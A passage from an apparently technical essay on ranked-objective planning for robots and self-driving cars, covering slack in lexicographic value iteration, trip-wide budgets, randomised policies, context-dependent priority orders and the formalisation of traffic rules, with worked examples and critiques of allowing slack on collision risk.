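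In the worked case, the designer sets a slack of 1 per million on risk so that the car can pass slowly. If $\gamma = 0.99$, LVI converts this into a margin of 0.01 per million for each action. Passing instead of waiting adds the full 1 per million in one decision, so LVI discards it and the car waits 300 seconds, even though the slow pass is within the designer's slack if we ignore the slight effect of discounting. If the tow truck were three hours away, the car would wait three hours. The loss has no upper limit because the wait could be any length.

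Raising the margin to 1 would let the car pass, but it would also let the car add a unit of risk at each later hazard, and the guaranteed limit on total risk would rise to 100 per million. A margin that suits one large concession is therefore too high for a long series of them. LVI can't distinguish the two cases because it doesn't track how much slack the robot has already used.

### Slack as a budget for the whole trip

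Pineda and colleagues replaced the allowance for each action with a budget measured from the start of the trip. Miura and colleagues set this up for a stochastic shortest path problem, an MDP in which the robot tries to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost, usually without discounting. With $V_i^{\pi}(s_0)$ now standing for the expected total cost on objective $i$ from the starting state $s_0$, and $k$ objectives in all, the robot should choose

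$$\arg\min_{\pi} V_k^{\pi}(s_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_i^{\pi}(s_0) - V_i^{*}(s_0) \le \delta_i \ \text{ for all } i < k$$

The planner solves a series of constrained problems. It first finds $V_1^*$, the lowest possible value of the top-priority cost. It then finds $V_2^*$, the lowest value of the second cost that keeps the first at or below $V_1^* + \delta_1$, where $\delta_1$ is the allowed slack. It minimises the third cost while keeping the first two at or below $V_1^* + \delta_1$ and $V_2^* + \delta_2$, and so on.

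Each of these is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. Its unknowns, $x(s,a)$, are the expected number of times the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$. Every expected cost is a sum, $\sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,C_i(s,a)$, where $C_i(s,a)$ is the cost of taking action $a$ once in state $s$. Further equations require the robot to leave each state as often as it enters it, except at the start and the goal. In each state, the policy chooses each action with a probability equal to that action's share of the expected visits.

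An ordinary constrained MDP uses fixed limits, which can rule out every plan, as a limit of zero risk does in the worked case. Slack is measured from the best the robot can achieve, so the best policy for the earlier objectives always remains available when the planner turns to the next one. Miura and colleagues prove that a best policy exists and reaches the goal if some policy reaches the goal with certainty from every state and any policy that fails to do so has infinite cost on the top objective.

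The second assumption suits travel time, which is infinite for a car that never arrives, but it suits safety less well. If the top objective is collision risk and a parked car has almost none, the total collision risk of never arriving can be finite and very low. The theorem then does not guarantee that a car that puts safety first will reach its destination.

A budget for the whole trip can also allow a high risk in rare situations, because it limits an average over everything that might happen. Suppose the car meets a broken-down vehicle on one trip in a hundred. It ranks safety first, then law, then speed, and allows a slack of 1 per million on the risk of the trip but none on crossing the solid line. Squeezing past instead of waiting adds 49 per million to the risk whenever the car does it, but only 0.49 per million to the average trip. That is within the slack, so squeezing past remains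 an option after the safety comparison. It ties with waiting on the law and is faster, so the car squeezes past, at fifty times the risk of waiting.

LVI prevents this because its guarantee holds from every state. Once the car has stopped behind the vehicle, its remaining risk can exceed the lowest achievable risk by at most 1 per million. This gives the older method a safety advantage, even though it wastes much of the slack.

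*Abstractions in Reasoning for Long-Term Autonomy*, a 2019 dissertation by Wray, extends the idea from a single ranking to a graph of objectives, and applies it to planning routes for a self-driving car that accepts some extra travel time so that it can drive itself for longer. *Multi-Objective Policy Gradients with Topological Constraints* (2022) describes a version in which arrows run from higher objectives to lower ones, and each arrow has its own slack, the amount that the higher objective may lose to improve the lower one. A simple chain of arrows gives a lexicographic MDP, and several objectives that all point to a single one give a constrained MDP. The designer can place comfort and legal compliance both below safety without ranking them against each other. However, separate slacks can conflict. If the planner may add risk to improve legal compliance but not to save time, there may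 be no plan that satisfies both conditions when it optimizes speed.

### Why the best policy may have to randomise

Shakerinava and colleagues proved that, in the discounted problems they studied, a strict ranking always has a best policy that picks one action per state. This guarantee no longer holds when slack is treated as a budget.

Miura and colleagues show it with a robot that can take either of two paths to a goal. The upper path costs 0 on the first objective and 1 on the second, while the lower path costs 1 on the first and 0 on the second. The best possible score on the first objective is 0, and the slack is 0.3. If the robot takes the lower path with probability 0.3, its expected cost on the first objective is

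$$0.7 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 1 = 0.3$$

which uses the slack exactly. Its expected cost on the second objective is 0.7. A robot that may not randomise has to take the upper path every time, because always taking the lower path would cost 1 on the first objective. It then pays 1 on the second and leaves all its slack unused.

If the car's slack on risk is 0.5 instead of 1, the slow pass alone exceeds it, so the best permitted policy is the coin toss from the earlier example of a risk limit. The objection about accountability applies here too.

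A designer can require a policy that doesn't randomise, and Miura and colleagues agree that this is useful when people need to interpret the robot's behaviour. But Pineda and colleagues used an earlier result about constrained MDPs to prove that finding the best such policy is NP-hard.

A small routing problem shows the difficulty. Suppose a driver allows 10 extra seconds of travel in exchange for more time on roads where the car can drive itself, and the route offers three separate detours. One takes 6 extra seconds and gains 60 seconds of self-driving. The other two each take 5 extra seconds and gain 48. A planner that ranks detours by self-driving time gained per extra second, then takes whatever fits, would choose the 6-second detour first and have too little time left for either of the others. It would gain 60 seconds of self-driving, while the best choice, taking both 5-second detours,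 gains 96.

With 30 detours there are over a billion combinations, and every known method has to check an enormous number of them in the worst case. Randomising makes the problem easy because the car can in effect take part of a detour. It takes the 6-second detour on every trip and one of the 5-second detours on 80% of trips, which gives an average delay of exactly 10 seconds and an average gain of 98.4.

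*Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) gives a method for finding near-optimal policies that do not randomise. The method also covers limits on expected cost, a case that the paper says had been open for nearly 25 years. It adds to each state a demand, which is the value that the rest of the plan must still deliver. The demand supplies information that the state alone lacks, so the planner can solve the problem step by step. Rounding the demands keeps their number manageable without breaking the limits.

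Slack on an expected total is only one way to restrict a plan. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a self-driving car that seeks the quickest route while staying within its fuel limit at every moment, keeping its carbon dioxide emissions within a limit on average, and keeping the probability of excessive wear low. A limit on collision risk that holds at every moment would stop the car from using its whole risk allowance on one dangerous maneuver.

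### How the two methods compare in tests

Solving a linear program over every state is slow when there are many states. Miura and colleagues developed a search that starts from the robot's current state and adds only the states that the best plan found so far might reach. The search estimates the remaining cost from states it has not yet explored, and it still finds the best policy as long as these estimates never exceed the true cost.

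Their tests covered three kinds of problem. In a racing simulation, a car had to finish in few steps, avoid changing its velocity and keep out of unsafe places, in that order of priority. In a search-and-rescue problem, a vehicle had to find a survivor and bring her to safety quickly, with saving fuel as a lower priority. In the third, a hybrid car chose a route and when to run its engine, with travel time ranked first, energy use second and engine switching third.

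The researchers first compared the resulting policies with those from LVI while varying the slack. In a search-and-rescue problem, LVI's scores jumped as the slack grew, while the best randomised policies traded time for fuel gradually. On one racetrack, LVI gave up no time to improve the other objectives, but its scores on those objectives were not much worse. On two other tracks, the methods had similar scores, though LVI's fluctuated more. The arbitrarily bad results that the theory permits did not appear.

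Some fluctuation is unavoidable with three or more objectives. More slack on the first objective can improve the second, and Miura and colleagues point out that this tightens the limit under which the planner optimises the third. In the worked case, suppose the car can't wait, ranks safety, law and speed in that order, and has no slack on the solid line. With a slack of 3 per million on risk, it chooses the fast pass, because that spends less time over the line than the slow one, and is delayed by 5 seconds. With a slack of 48 per million, the squeeze becomes available. The car chooses it because it does best on law, but the delay rises to 8 seconds.

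The new search was often much faster than solving for every state, but not always. On an open racetrack with 74,636 states and a slack of 1 on each of the first two objectives, the full linear program took 813 seconds and the fastest search took 26. On a second track, with a slack of 0.1, the simplest version of the search took 379 seconds because its estimates were poor, while the full linear program took 58. A version that reused information from solving the first objective took 45 seconds.

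In the larger search-and-rescue problems, some with more than 88 million states, the full program solved none of the 30 cases in any setting within an hour of computing time and 2 gigabytes of memory. The searches solved 17 to 28 of the 30. In the easiest setting, the most successful search generated only about 3,300 states on average.

The search cut the hybrid car's planning time from about three minutes to about one on a route between two Massachusetts towns. About a minute of planning is acceptable before a trip, but too slow for a car that has just come up behind a stopped vehicle.

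### When the robot can't observe everything

So far the robot has always known its state. A real car can't see around a corner, and a camera that watches the driver may mistake tiredness for concentration. Wray and Zilberstein extended ranked planning with slack to such cases, using partially observable MDPs, or POMDPs. The robot keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state, and revises it after every observation. If it held belief $b$, took action $a$ and observed $\omega$, its new belief is

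$$b'(s') = c\; O(a,s',\omega) \sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\, b(s)$$

where $O(a,s',\omega)$ is the probability of that observation in the new state and $c$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Their test used a driver monitor that is right 75% of the time, and a 10% chance at each step that an attentive driver becomes tired. Suppose the car puts the chance that the driver is tired at 20%. If a tired driver stays tired, the chance rises to 28% by the next intersection, before any observation. A reading of "tired" then raises it to

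$$\frac{0.75 \times 0.28}{0.75 \times 0.28 + 0.25 \times 0.72} \approx 54\%$$

and a second such reading raises it to about 81%. The car chooses its roads according to this number, minimising travel time first and using slack to favour roads where it can drive itself.

The bound $\eta = (1-\gamma)\delta$ carries over unchanged if the planner handles every possible belief. Beliefs form a continuum, however, so practical planners calculate values for a sample of them, and this introduces an error. To keep the guarantee, Wray and Zilberstein reduce the margin:

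$$\eta_i = \max\left\{0,\ (1-\gamma)\,\delta_i - \frac{R_i^{\max} - R_i^{\min}}{1-\gamma}\,\delta_B\right\}$$

Here $\delta_B$ is the greatest distance from any belief to the nearest sampled one, and $R_i^{\max} - R_i^{\min}$ is the range of the rewards.

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a slack of 10 seconds and travel times that vary by up to a minute between roads, the correction reduces the margin to zero unless $\delta_B$ is below about 0.000017. Getting $\delta_B$ that low would require roughly 60,000 sampled levels of tiredness at each location, even if the car's location were always known. The smallest city problem in the study, in Austin, used 230 sampled beliefs in total. A planner that enforced the guarantee would therefore usually have no slack and would return to the strict order that slack was meant to replace.

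### Objectives stated as quantiles

A plan with a good expected total can still lead to bad outcomes. Suppose one route is on time on 90% of trips and 300 seconds late on the rest, while another is always 40 seconds late. The first has the shorter average delay, 30 seconds, but someone with a train to catch may prefer the second. Li and Sun (2017) rank objectives that describe particular parts of the distribution of outcomes in *Solving Multi-Objective MDP with Lexicographic Preference*.

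The method ranks the possible end states from worst to best. The $\tau$-quantile of a policy is the first end state, counting up from the worst, at which the probability of doing that badly or worse reaches $\tau$. For the two routes, the 5% quantile is 300 seconds late for the first and 40 seconds late for the second. The robot first chooses the policies with the best quantile at a low $\tau$, such as 5%, and from these keeps the ones least likely to end in a state worse than that quantile. It then moves to a higher quantile, such as the median.

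Li and Sun turn this into an ordinary lexicographic MDP. If they know the best achievable value of a quantile, they give the robot a reward of 1 for ending in a state at least that good and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is then the probability of doing at least that well. If they do not know the value, they search for it by bisection. The planner works backwards from the last step and keeps only the actions that are exactly optimal for each objective in turn. This finds the true optimum, which LVI is not guaranteed to do.

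In the worked case, a quantile acts much like a fixed risk limit. The end states are ranked from worst to best, starting with a crash, then long delays, then short ones, and $\tau$ is set at 3 in a million. The probability of a crash is 5 in a million for the fast pass and 50 in a million for the squeeze. Both exceed $\tau$, so the quantile for each of these plans is a crash. The quantile is a 300-second delay for waiting and a 12-second delay for the slow pass, so the car passes slowly. If $\tau$ were set at a conventional figure such as 5%, all the crash probabilities would be far too small to affect the quantile, and it would give no protection against crashes.

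Li and Sun's method has no slack, and the scarcity of ties affects it too. Many policies may share the same quantile, but the planner then minimises a probability exactly. This will usually leave only one policy, so the median would rarely affect the choice.

### Slack on the task to limit side effects

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020) use slack to deal with harm that the designer did not foresee. A robot's model always leaves things out, so a plan that looks best in the model may do damage that the model does not represent. A warehouse robot whose model covers only distance, for example, might drag a pallet across a floor that scratches easily. In their method, the robot learns a penalty for such side effects from various forms of feedback while it operates. The assigned task ranks first, with slack, and avoiding side effects ranks second. In tests on three problems, this approach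 reduced side effects.

Without slack, the penalty would almost never change the robot's behaviour, because it could only affect the choice among equally good ways of doing the task. If the robot's quickest route takes 60 seconds and scratches the floor, while a clean route takes 70, a slack of 10 seconds makes it take the clean route. With a slack of 9 seconds, a robot that doesn't randomise scratches the floor every time. The slack therefore sets the most time the owner will give up to avoid the damage, however serious the damage is. That is reasonable for scratches. If the feedback showed that the robot was knocking people over, avoiding injury would have to move to the top of the ranking, because preventing injuries shouldn't depend on whether it takes more than 10 extra seconds.

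### Slack on safety

Wray, Zilberstein and their co-authors motivate slack partly with the idea of accepting a minimal risk for a large saving, but their experiments instead allow losses of travel time, energy or smoothness. In the racing problem, avoiding unsafe places is the lowest-ranked objective. Drivers can easily be asked whether they mind losing 10 seconds. Allowing slack on collision risk means deciding to make the car more dangerous than it has to be, by a stated amount, to improve a less important objective.

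That may well be justified. In the fleet that meets the broken-down vehicle a million times, a slack of 1 per million allows one extra collision on average and saves 80,000 hours. Most people accept comparable exchanges whenever they drive somewhere they don't need to go. But the slack allows the same extra risk for a much smaller saving. If somebody were due to clear the road in 13 seconds instead of 300, the car would still pass slowly, doubling its risk and crossing the line to save one second. The fleet would then save about 12 days of waiting for each extra collision, instead of about nine years. The car accepts extra risk up to the limit of the slack for any gain, however small, and refuses to go beyond that limit however large the gain. The cautious weighted sum in the earlier example handles this better, since it makes the car wait whenever it expects to lose less than 94.5 seconds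 by waiting.

The amount of slack also means little without a unit, such as per manoeuvre or per trip. An extra risk of 1 per million may be negligible for one manoeuvre, but a car that took it on 50 manoeuvres in a trip would add as much risk as squeezing past the broken-down vehicle once. The same slack allows a 2.5% increase in risk on a dangerous road where the safest plan carries a risk of 40 per million, but about a hundredfold increase on a quiet road where the safest plan carries 0.01 per million.

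Engineers can justify part of the slack on purely technical grounds, with evidence about measurement error. If they can estimate collision risk only to within 0.5 per million either way, a measured difference of less than 1 per million between two plans may not be real, and ignoring it gives up no demonstrable safety. They should reduce this part of the slack as their measurements improve. They also need to check that the errors aren't biased in one direction, because a model that consistently underestimated the danger of passing would make the car choose the worse plan every time.

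Any slack beyond measurement error trades safety for something else, and technical knowledge doesn't entitle anyone to make that trade for other people. A passenger can reasonably decide how much of their own time or comfort to give up, but the extra risk of a slow pass also falls on the people in the oncoming car, who save no time and don't know the setting exists. A public authority that answers to both groups would be better placed to set the slack than the passenger or the manufacturer.

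Miura and colleagues assume that for some problems designers will find it easier to specify an acceptable loss than a fixed limit. This is plausible for travel time, but I expect the reverse for collision risk, because a regulator can compare a fixed limit with the record of human drivers and check it against the collisions that happen. To check slack, the regulator would also have to know the risk of the safest plan. The car usually didn't carry out that plan, and perhaps only the manufacturer's software estimated its risk.

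## Priority orders that change with the situation

A single order, with or without slack, applies the same priorities throughout a trip, but people often want priorities to change on the way. The 2015 model by Wray and colleagues allows for this by assigning each state to exactly one group and giving each group its own order.

In their driving experiment, travel time ranks first while the driver is alert, and fatigue ranks first once the driver is tired. Slack on the bottom objective has no effect, so the 10 seconds of slack on travel time matters only while the driver is alert. With more objectives, setting slack is less flexible because each objective has a single slack value that stays the same in every group.

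A state in the experiment consists of the current intersection and the previous one, whether the driver is tired, and whether the car is driving itself. At each intersection the car picks a road and, if the speed limit is at least 30 miles per hour, decides whether to drive itself. An alert driver becomes tired with probability 0.1 at each step. The time cost is the number of seconds on the road, plus 5 seconds for lights, turns and traffic. The fatigue cost grows with time on the road while a tired driver is steering, and is close to zero otherwise.

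The car needs a second order even though this fatigue penalty hardly counts while the driver is alert. An alert driver has a 65% chance of becoming tired within ten steps, and a car that always ranked fatigue first would send alert drivers on long detours to guard against that. With time ranked first, the car can use only the 10 seconds of slack for this precaution.

On a map of streets north of Boston Common, the policy chose routes that matched the two priority orders. Wray and colleagues describe this as maximising driver safety, but their model does not include crashes. The safety benefit depends on the reasonable assumption that tired people are safer when they drive less.

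### Why no single set of weights will do

Wray and colleagues also prove that a weighted sum cannot always reproduce a policy of this kind. Their proof uses four states in two separate pairs. In each state the robot can stay or move to the other state in the pair. The following rewards give the weight thresholds in the proof:

| State | Can move to | Reward per step, objective 1 | Reward per step, objective 2 | Objective ranked first |
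|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | $s_2$ | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| $s_2$ | $s_1$ | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| $s_3$ | $s_4$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $s_4$ | $s_3$ | 0 | 2 | 2 |

In every state, staying earns the most on the objective that ranks first there, so the robot always stays.

If weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ that add up to 1 replace the orders, each step in $s_1$ is worth $2w_1$ and each step in $s_2$ is worth $w_2$. If these values differ, the robot leaves the state that is worth less. It can stay in both only if $2w_1 = w_2$, so $w_1$ must be 1/3, and even then only if it breaks ties in favour of staying. In the other pair, staying in both states requires $w_1 = 2w_2$, so $w_1$ must be 2/3, and no weights meet both conditions.

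A large enough weight can reproduce one strict order in a finite, known problem, but no single weight works here because the robot needs different weights in different places. The proof rules out only weighted sums of these two rewards, not every scalar reward. A designer could write a new reward that gives 1 for staying and 0 for leaving, but would already have to know the right policy.

### When the calculation fails to settle

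Lexicographic value iteration computes values for one group of states at a time, holding the values in the other groups fixed. It cycles through the groups until no values change. The values always converge within a group but may not converge across groups.

Suppose a robot can be in room X, where objective 1 ranks first, or in room Y, where objective 2 ranks first. There is no slack, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. Staying in X earns 0.1 per step on objective 1. Staying in Y earns 0.3 per step on objective 1 and 0.1 per step on objective 2. Moving from Y to X earns 0.5 on objective 2. All other rewards are zero.

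- If the robot would stay in Y, it should leave X, because going to Y is worth 2.7 on objective 1 and staying in X is worth 1.
- If it leaves X, it should also leave Y, because going back and forth is worth about 2.6 on objective 2 and staying in Y is worth 1.
- If it leaves Y, it should stay in X, because going back and forth earns nothing on objective 1.
- If it stays in X, it should stay in Y, because leaving earns 0.5 once and staying is worth 1.

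The last answer leads back to the first, so the calculation never ends.

Wray and colleagues exclude such cases by assumption. While the method works on one group of states, the values outside the group must not change by more than the values inside it, and once the group has settled, it must stay settled. The group with the largest error therefore settles first, and the others adapt to it. Wray and colleagues suggest that this can happen in problems with a goal, where the states in one group depend on the values in the group containing the goal.

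They also describe the groups as players in a game and show that the resulting policy is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no group can do better by its own priorities if it alone changes its actions. The two rooms have no such equilibrium. Even where one exists, it can be a poor plan for the whole trip, since two groups might both gain if they changed their actions together.

### Contexts and their ranking

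The 2015 model requires the designer to divide the states into groups by hand, which is awkward when a place belongs to several categories. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian, 2025) replaces these groups with contexts. A context is a set of external features, such as those of a construction zone, that determines both the order of the objectives and their reward functions. The reward for the same action can therefore differ between contexts, which the 2015 model does not allow.

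A mapping, $\mathcal{Z}$, assigns each state to one context. When several contexts fit, $\mathcal{Z}$ assigns the state to the one that ranks highest in $\Omega$, a separate ranking of the contexts. For example, a city street with an uneven surface may count as both an urban area and a construction zone.

Planning in this contextual LMDP takes four steps:

1. For each context, compute a policy as if that context applied everywhere.
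2. Merge the policies. In each state, the robot takes the action from the policy for that state's context.
3. Look for conflicts, meaning states from which the robot has no chance of reaching the goal. The planner gives the goal a reward of 1 and everything else 0, then computes the values of the merged policy. A state with a value of zero has a conflict.
4. Repair the policy. The planner starts with the lowest-ranked context involved in a conflict, together with any contexts ranked below it. It recomputes their actions while keeping those of higher-ranked contexts fixed, and checks again. If a conflict remains, it also frees the next context up, and so on.

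### A robot that never arrives

A small warehouse shows why the merged policy may need repair. The robot can reach the delivery point from place A, where the floor is slippery, by a wet ramp. It can also reach it from place B, where people work, through a narrow corridor. In A, avoiding slip damage ranks first. In B, avoiding inconvenience to the workers ranks first. The slippery-floor context ranks above the worker context. These costs are invented:

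| Move | Slip damage | Inconvenience |
|---|---|---|
| A to the delivery point, by the ramp | 3 | 0 |
| A to B | 1 | 0 |
| B to the delivery point, through the corridor | 0 | 3 |
| B to A | 0 | 1 |

The policy for slippery floors sends a robot at A to B and then through the corridor, which causes 1 unit of slip damage instead of 3. The policy for worker areas sends a robot at B to A and then up the ramp, which causes 1 unit of inconvenience instead of 3. Each policy is sensible alone, but the merged policy takes only the first move from each, so the robot moves back and forth between A and B forever.

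The check detects this immediately. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the values of A and B are each 0.9 times the other, so both are zero.

To repair the policy, the planner keeps the move from A to B, because slippery floors rank higher, and recomputes the action at B. Going back to A would now lead straight back to B. Circling forever would cause 1 unit of inconvenience every two steps, or $1/(1-0.9^2) \approx 5.3$ after discounting. The corridor causes only 3, so the robot takes it. The values are now 0.9 at B and 0.81 at A, and the conflict is gone. With the opposite ranking of contexts, the robot would have risked the wet ramp instead of inconveniencing the workers.

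The repair can fail. If going from B to A caused only half a unit of inconvenience, circling for ever would cause about 2.6 units in total, less than taking the corridor. The robot would still turn back at B. Recomputing both contexts wouldn't help, and the algorithm would stop with the robot still circling, although a route to the goal exists. Rustagi and colleagues offer a proof that their repair finds a conflict-free policy whenever one exists. This example is consistent with the proof only if the policy must also rank best under the priority orders. Never arriving may rank best under an order that puts caution ahead of arriving, as with the parked car that has almost no collision risk.

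The check also misses faults that leave the goal within reach. Suppose a car ranks safety first in the city and time first on the ring road. The city policy may choose the ring road as the safest way home, because it is computed as if the car would put safety first all the way. On the ring road, the car then drives faster than the city policy accounted for. It still gets home, so the planner detects no conflict.

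### Tests in simulation and on a TurtleBot

Rustagi and colleagues tested the method on three simulated robots, each with three objectives and three contexts:

| Robot | Contexts, highest-ranked first | Objective ranked first in each |
|---|---|---|
| Underwater robot collecting samples | Near coral with a sample; ordinary water; eddy currents | Avoiding coral damage; depositing the sample; saving battery |
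| Taxi | Roads where it can drive itself; ordinary streets; potholes with a passenger aboard | Using such roads; quick drop-off; comfort |
| Warehouse robot | Slippery floor; ordinary floor; narrow corridors with workers | Avoiding slip damage; quick delivery; avoiding inconvenience |

They compared it with a version that skips the repair, the 2015 model adapted to several contexts, and a neural network that takes the objective weights as input. The results are averages over 100 trials in five versions of each problem. Each cell gives the percentage of conflicts, then the percentage of trials in which the robot reached its goal.

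| Method | Underwater | Taxi | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 model, adapted | 40.4 / 39.2 | 13.1 / 88.7 | 34.2 / 28.3 |
| Neural network | 28.7 / 62.4 | 4.2 / 98.6 | 11.2 / 94.1 |
| Contexts without repair | 19.8 / 88.4 | 6.7 / 95.2 | 34.2 / 83.0 |
| Contexts with repair | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
| With repair, mapping learned | 0 / 97.2 | 0 / 62.8 | 0 / 96.4 |

The two numbers in a cell need not add up to 100, because a robot can often reach its goal without entering a state that has a conflict. Conflicts like the one in the A and B example are evidently common. When the method was given the mapping, the repair removed all conflicts in these problems, and every robot reached its goal.

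The tests are weaker evidence that the robots respected their priorities. Rustagi and colleagues mainly judged each method by its worst objective, measured as a share of the best achievable score. Their method with the given mapping scored highest on this measure in all three problems, although others sometimes beat it on a single objective. But a strict order is supposed to sacrifice a lower objective for a higher one. A good worst score shows balance, which a robot could achieve while breaking the order where it matters.

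They also ran the warehouse task on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, which used a laser scanner and a map to locate itself while collecting and delivering an object indoors. Over five trials, the full method scored 0.90 out of 1 on avoiding slip damage and 0.93 on avoiding inconvenience to workers. The adapted 2015 model scored 0.72 and 0.94, and the neural network 0.43 and 0.83. Without the repair, the robot never reached the goal and scored zero on both. Five trials are enough to show that the robot gets stuck without the repair, but too few to show that the adapted 2015 model is better than the full method at avoiding inconvenience.

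### Learning which context applies

A designer may know what each context requires but not which places belong to it. Rustagi and colleagues infer the mapping from demonstrations by an expert. For a state $s$, an observed reward vector $\vec{r}$ and a set of demonstrations $\tau$, the probability of context $c$ is

$$\Pr(c \mid s, \vec{r}, \tau) \propto \sum_{a} \Pr(\vec{r} \mid s,a,c)\,\Pr(a \mid s,c,\tau)\,\Pr(c \mid \tau)$$

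The first factor is 1 if the rewards match those of the context and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the expert took the action that the context's policy would take in that state, and 0 otherwise. If the expert turns away from a narrow corridor and only the worker policy would do the same, the state must belong to the worker context. If the expert goes straight on and all the policies would too, the demonstration does not help identify the context. For states that the expert never visited, the method can use only the rewards. When contexts are equally likely, it chooses the highest-ranked one.

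With ten demonstrations per problem, the underwater and warehouse robots reached the goal in 97.2% and 96.4% of trials, but the taxi did so in only 62.8%. The taxi's result had a reported spread of about 36 percentage points, so the method must have worked well in some cases and very badly in others. The table still shows no conflicts for the taxi, because a conflict means no chance of reaching the goal, and even a policy that arrived once in a thousand attempts would not count as one.

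These demonstrations came from a simulated expert with complete knowledge of the problem. Human experts make mistakes, and because the factors are 0 and 1, one wrong action would rule out the true context for that state. Rustagi and colleagues expect more data to improve the learned mapping, which is likely if the demonstrations are correct.

### What a misread context costs

A slightly wrong weight usually changes a plan a little or not at all. A wrong context can reverse the whole order. Suppose that a driver monitor is right 75% of the time and that one driver in ten is tired. After a reading of "tired", the probability that the driver really is tired is

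$$\frac{0.75 \times 0.1}{0.75 \times 0.1 + 0.25 \times 0.9} = 25\%$$

The driver is still more likely to be alert than tired. A car that always used the priority order for the more likely context would rank time first after either reading, so every tired driver would get the order meant for alert drivers.

A better rule would consider which mistake is worse. If the car ranked fatigue first whenever the chance that the driver was tired exceeded 10%, a "tired" reading would change the order, but an "alert" reading would not, because it lowers the chance to under 4%. Three quarters of tired drivers would then get the right order, and a quarter of alert drivers would get a longer route they didn't need.

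The rule of choosing the highest-ranked context in a tie helps only when contexts are equally likely, and it is cautious only if the context that protects people ranks high. In the warehouse test, the worker context ranks lowest, so in a tie the robot chooses another context even when people are in the corridor. The repair also starts with the worker context, so when plans conflict, the planner first changes how the robot behaves near people.

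Robots can also identify the context before they start the task. In *Multi-Robot Coordination for Planning under Context Uncertainty*, Rustagi, Wray and Saisubramanian (2026) do this for teams of robots, and warn that acting on the wrong context can lead to unsafe behaviour. The robots start with several possible contexts and visit landmarks that narrow them down, sometimes in formation. For example, several underwater robots form a ring around a crevice and measure the flow together to tell a coral zone from an area of eddy currents. Once a single context remains, the robots plan their paths using its priority order. In a laboratory version of the underwater task, five small robots formed a chain at one landmark, then four of them formed a ring at another and found that they were in a coral zone. Planning took less than 6 seconds in total, compared with 40 to 120 seconds for the other combinations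 of methods tested.

The method assumes that an observation never rules out the true context, so these tests can't measure the effect of a misreading. Searching for the context is also risky, because the tests used an ordinary planner to take the team to the landmarks, and it followed no priority order and only prevented collisions between robots. A team could damage coral before learning that protecting it is the top priority.

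### When safety ranks second

Rustagi and colleagues introduced contexts in 2025 with the example of a car that has three objectives: travel time, pedestrian safety and avoiding uneven surfaces. Pedestrian safety ranks first in busy urban areas. Travel time ranks first on highways, because they are built for speed and usually have no pedestrians. In construction zones, avoiding uneven surfaces ranks first and pedestrian safety second.

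The absence of pedestrians is a poor reason to rank travel time above pedestrian safety on highways. If there are none, every plan ties on pedestrian safety, so a car that ranks that first will choose by travel time anyway. The two orders differ only when somebody is on the road, such as a driver who has got out of a broken-down car. The time-first order then accepts any risk to that person to save a second. The construction-zone order is even stranger, because road workers are on foot and the car would put them in more danger to avoid a bump.

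Estimated risk is never exactly zero, so a strict safety-first car would crawl along an empty highway. More slack on safety would solve this problem and still cap the extra risk. Behind the broken-down vehicle, a car that ranks safety first, with a slack of 1 per million, and speed second passes slowly at a risk of 2 per million. A car that ranks time first passes fast, at a risk of 5 per million, to save another 7 seconds. If squeezing past took 4 seconds instead of 8, the time-first car would do that instead, taking ten times the risk to save one more second. The 2015 model would need only a small extension to let the context change the slack but not the order.

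The 2026 warehouse test raises the same difficulty. Its robots rank avoiding human zones first when there is human traffic, but last when the warehouse has a backlog or congested aisles. A warehouse with a backlog may well have human traffic too, and because the model allows only one context at a time, someone has to decide which one applies. Rustagi and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that defining contexts and their priority orders is partly an ethical matter, and that the choice often rests on experts' subjective views.

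A robot can change its behaviour without changing its priorities. Wray built a home healthcare robot that delivers medicine, cleans and watches for falls. The fall monitor runs all the time, and calling for help or asking whether someone needs it always takes precedence over moving around the house. When nobody has fallen, the monitor makes no request and the robot can clean. In a demonstration in a real household, the robot detected a fall, interrupted its cleaning and called for assistance. The monitor can still miss a fall, but an error about the situation cannot change the priority order to put cleaning above a person's safety.

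## Writing traffic rules as a ranked rulebook

A planner can rank legal compliance only if it can measure compliance as a number. In the worked case, that number is the time spent over the solid line. Traffic law forbids crossing the line but doesn't define how to measure a breach, so somebody has to choose a measure. A real car must also obey many traffic rules, which can conflict with each other.

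### From legal text to formula

In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020) turned German motorway law into formulas in four steps. First, they gathered material on each rule from the German road traffic regulation (StVO), the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, court decisions and lawyers' advice. Second, they rewrote each rule as a precise sentence in ordinary language, which lawyers could check. Third, they defined the facts each sentence depends on, such as whether a line is solid or dashed. Fourth, they combined these facts into a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for requirements over time.

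The StVO requires drivers, as a general rule, to keep far enough back to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. To turn that into a distance, an engineer has to assume how hard each vehicle can brake. If both travel at 30 m/s, a leader that can brake at 10 m/s² needs 45 metres to stop, and a follower that can brake at 8 m/s² needs 56.25. The gap must be at least 11.25 metres, plus whatever the follower covers before its brakes act. Maierhofer and colleagues apply the rule to every vehicle ahead in the same lane, except one that has just cut in. In that case, the following car gets a fixed time to restore the gap.

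Their paper sets out nine rules on matters such as speed limits, U-turns and keeping a lane free for emergency vehicles in a traffic jam. They evaluated the rules on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff (2022), in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, did the same for junctions with traffic lights, signs or neither. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) covers dual carriageways.

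More recent work combines these formulas with language models. *SanDRA* (2025) describes a system in which a language model proposes driving decisions and a separate program checks them against the formal rules, because a model given the rules only in its prompt may misinterpret them. *SafeAuto* (2025) gives a prompt for having a language model translate written driving rules into logic, with a rule about double yellow lines as its example.

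### Measuring satisfaction with signal temporal logic

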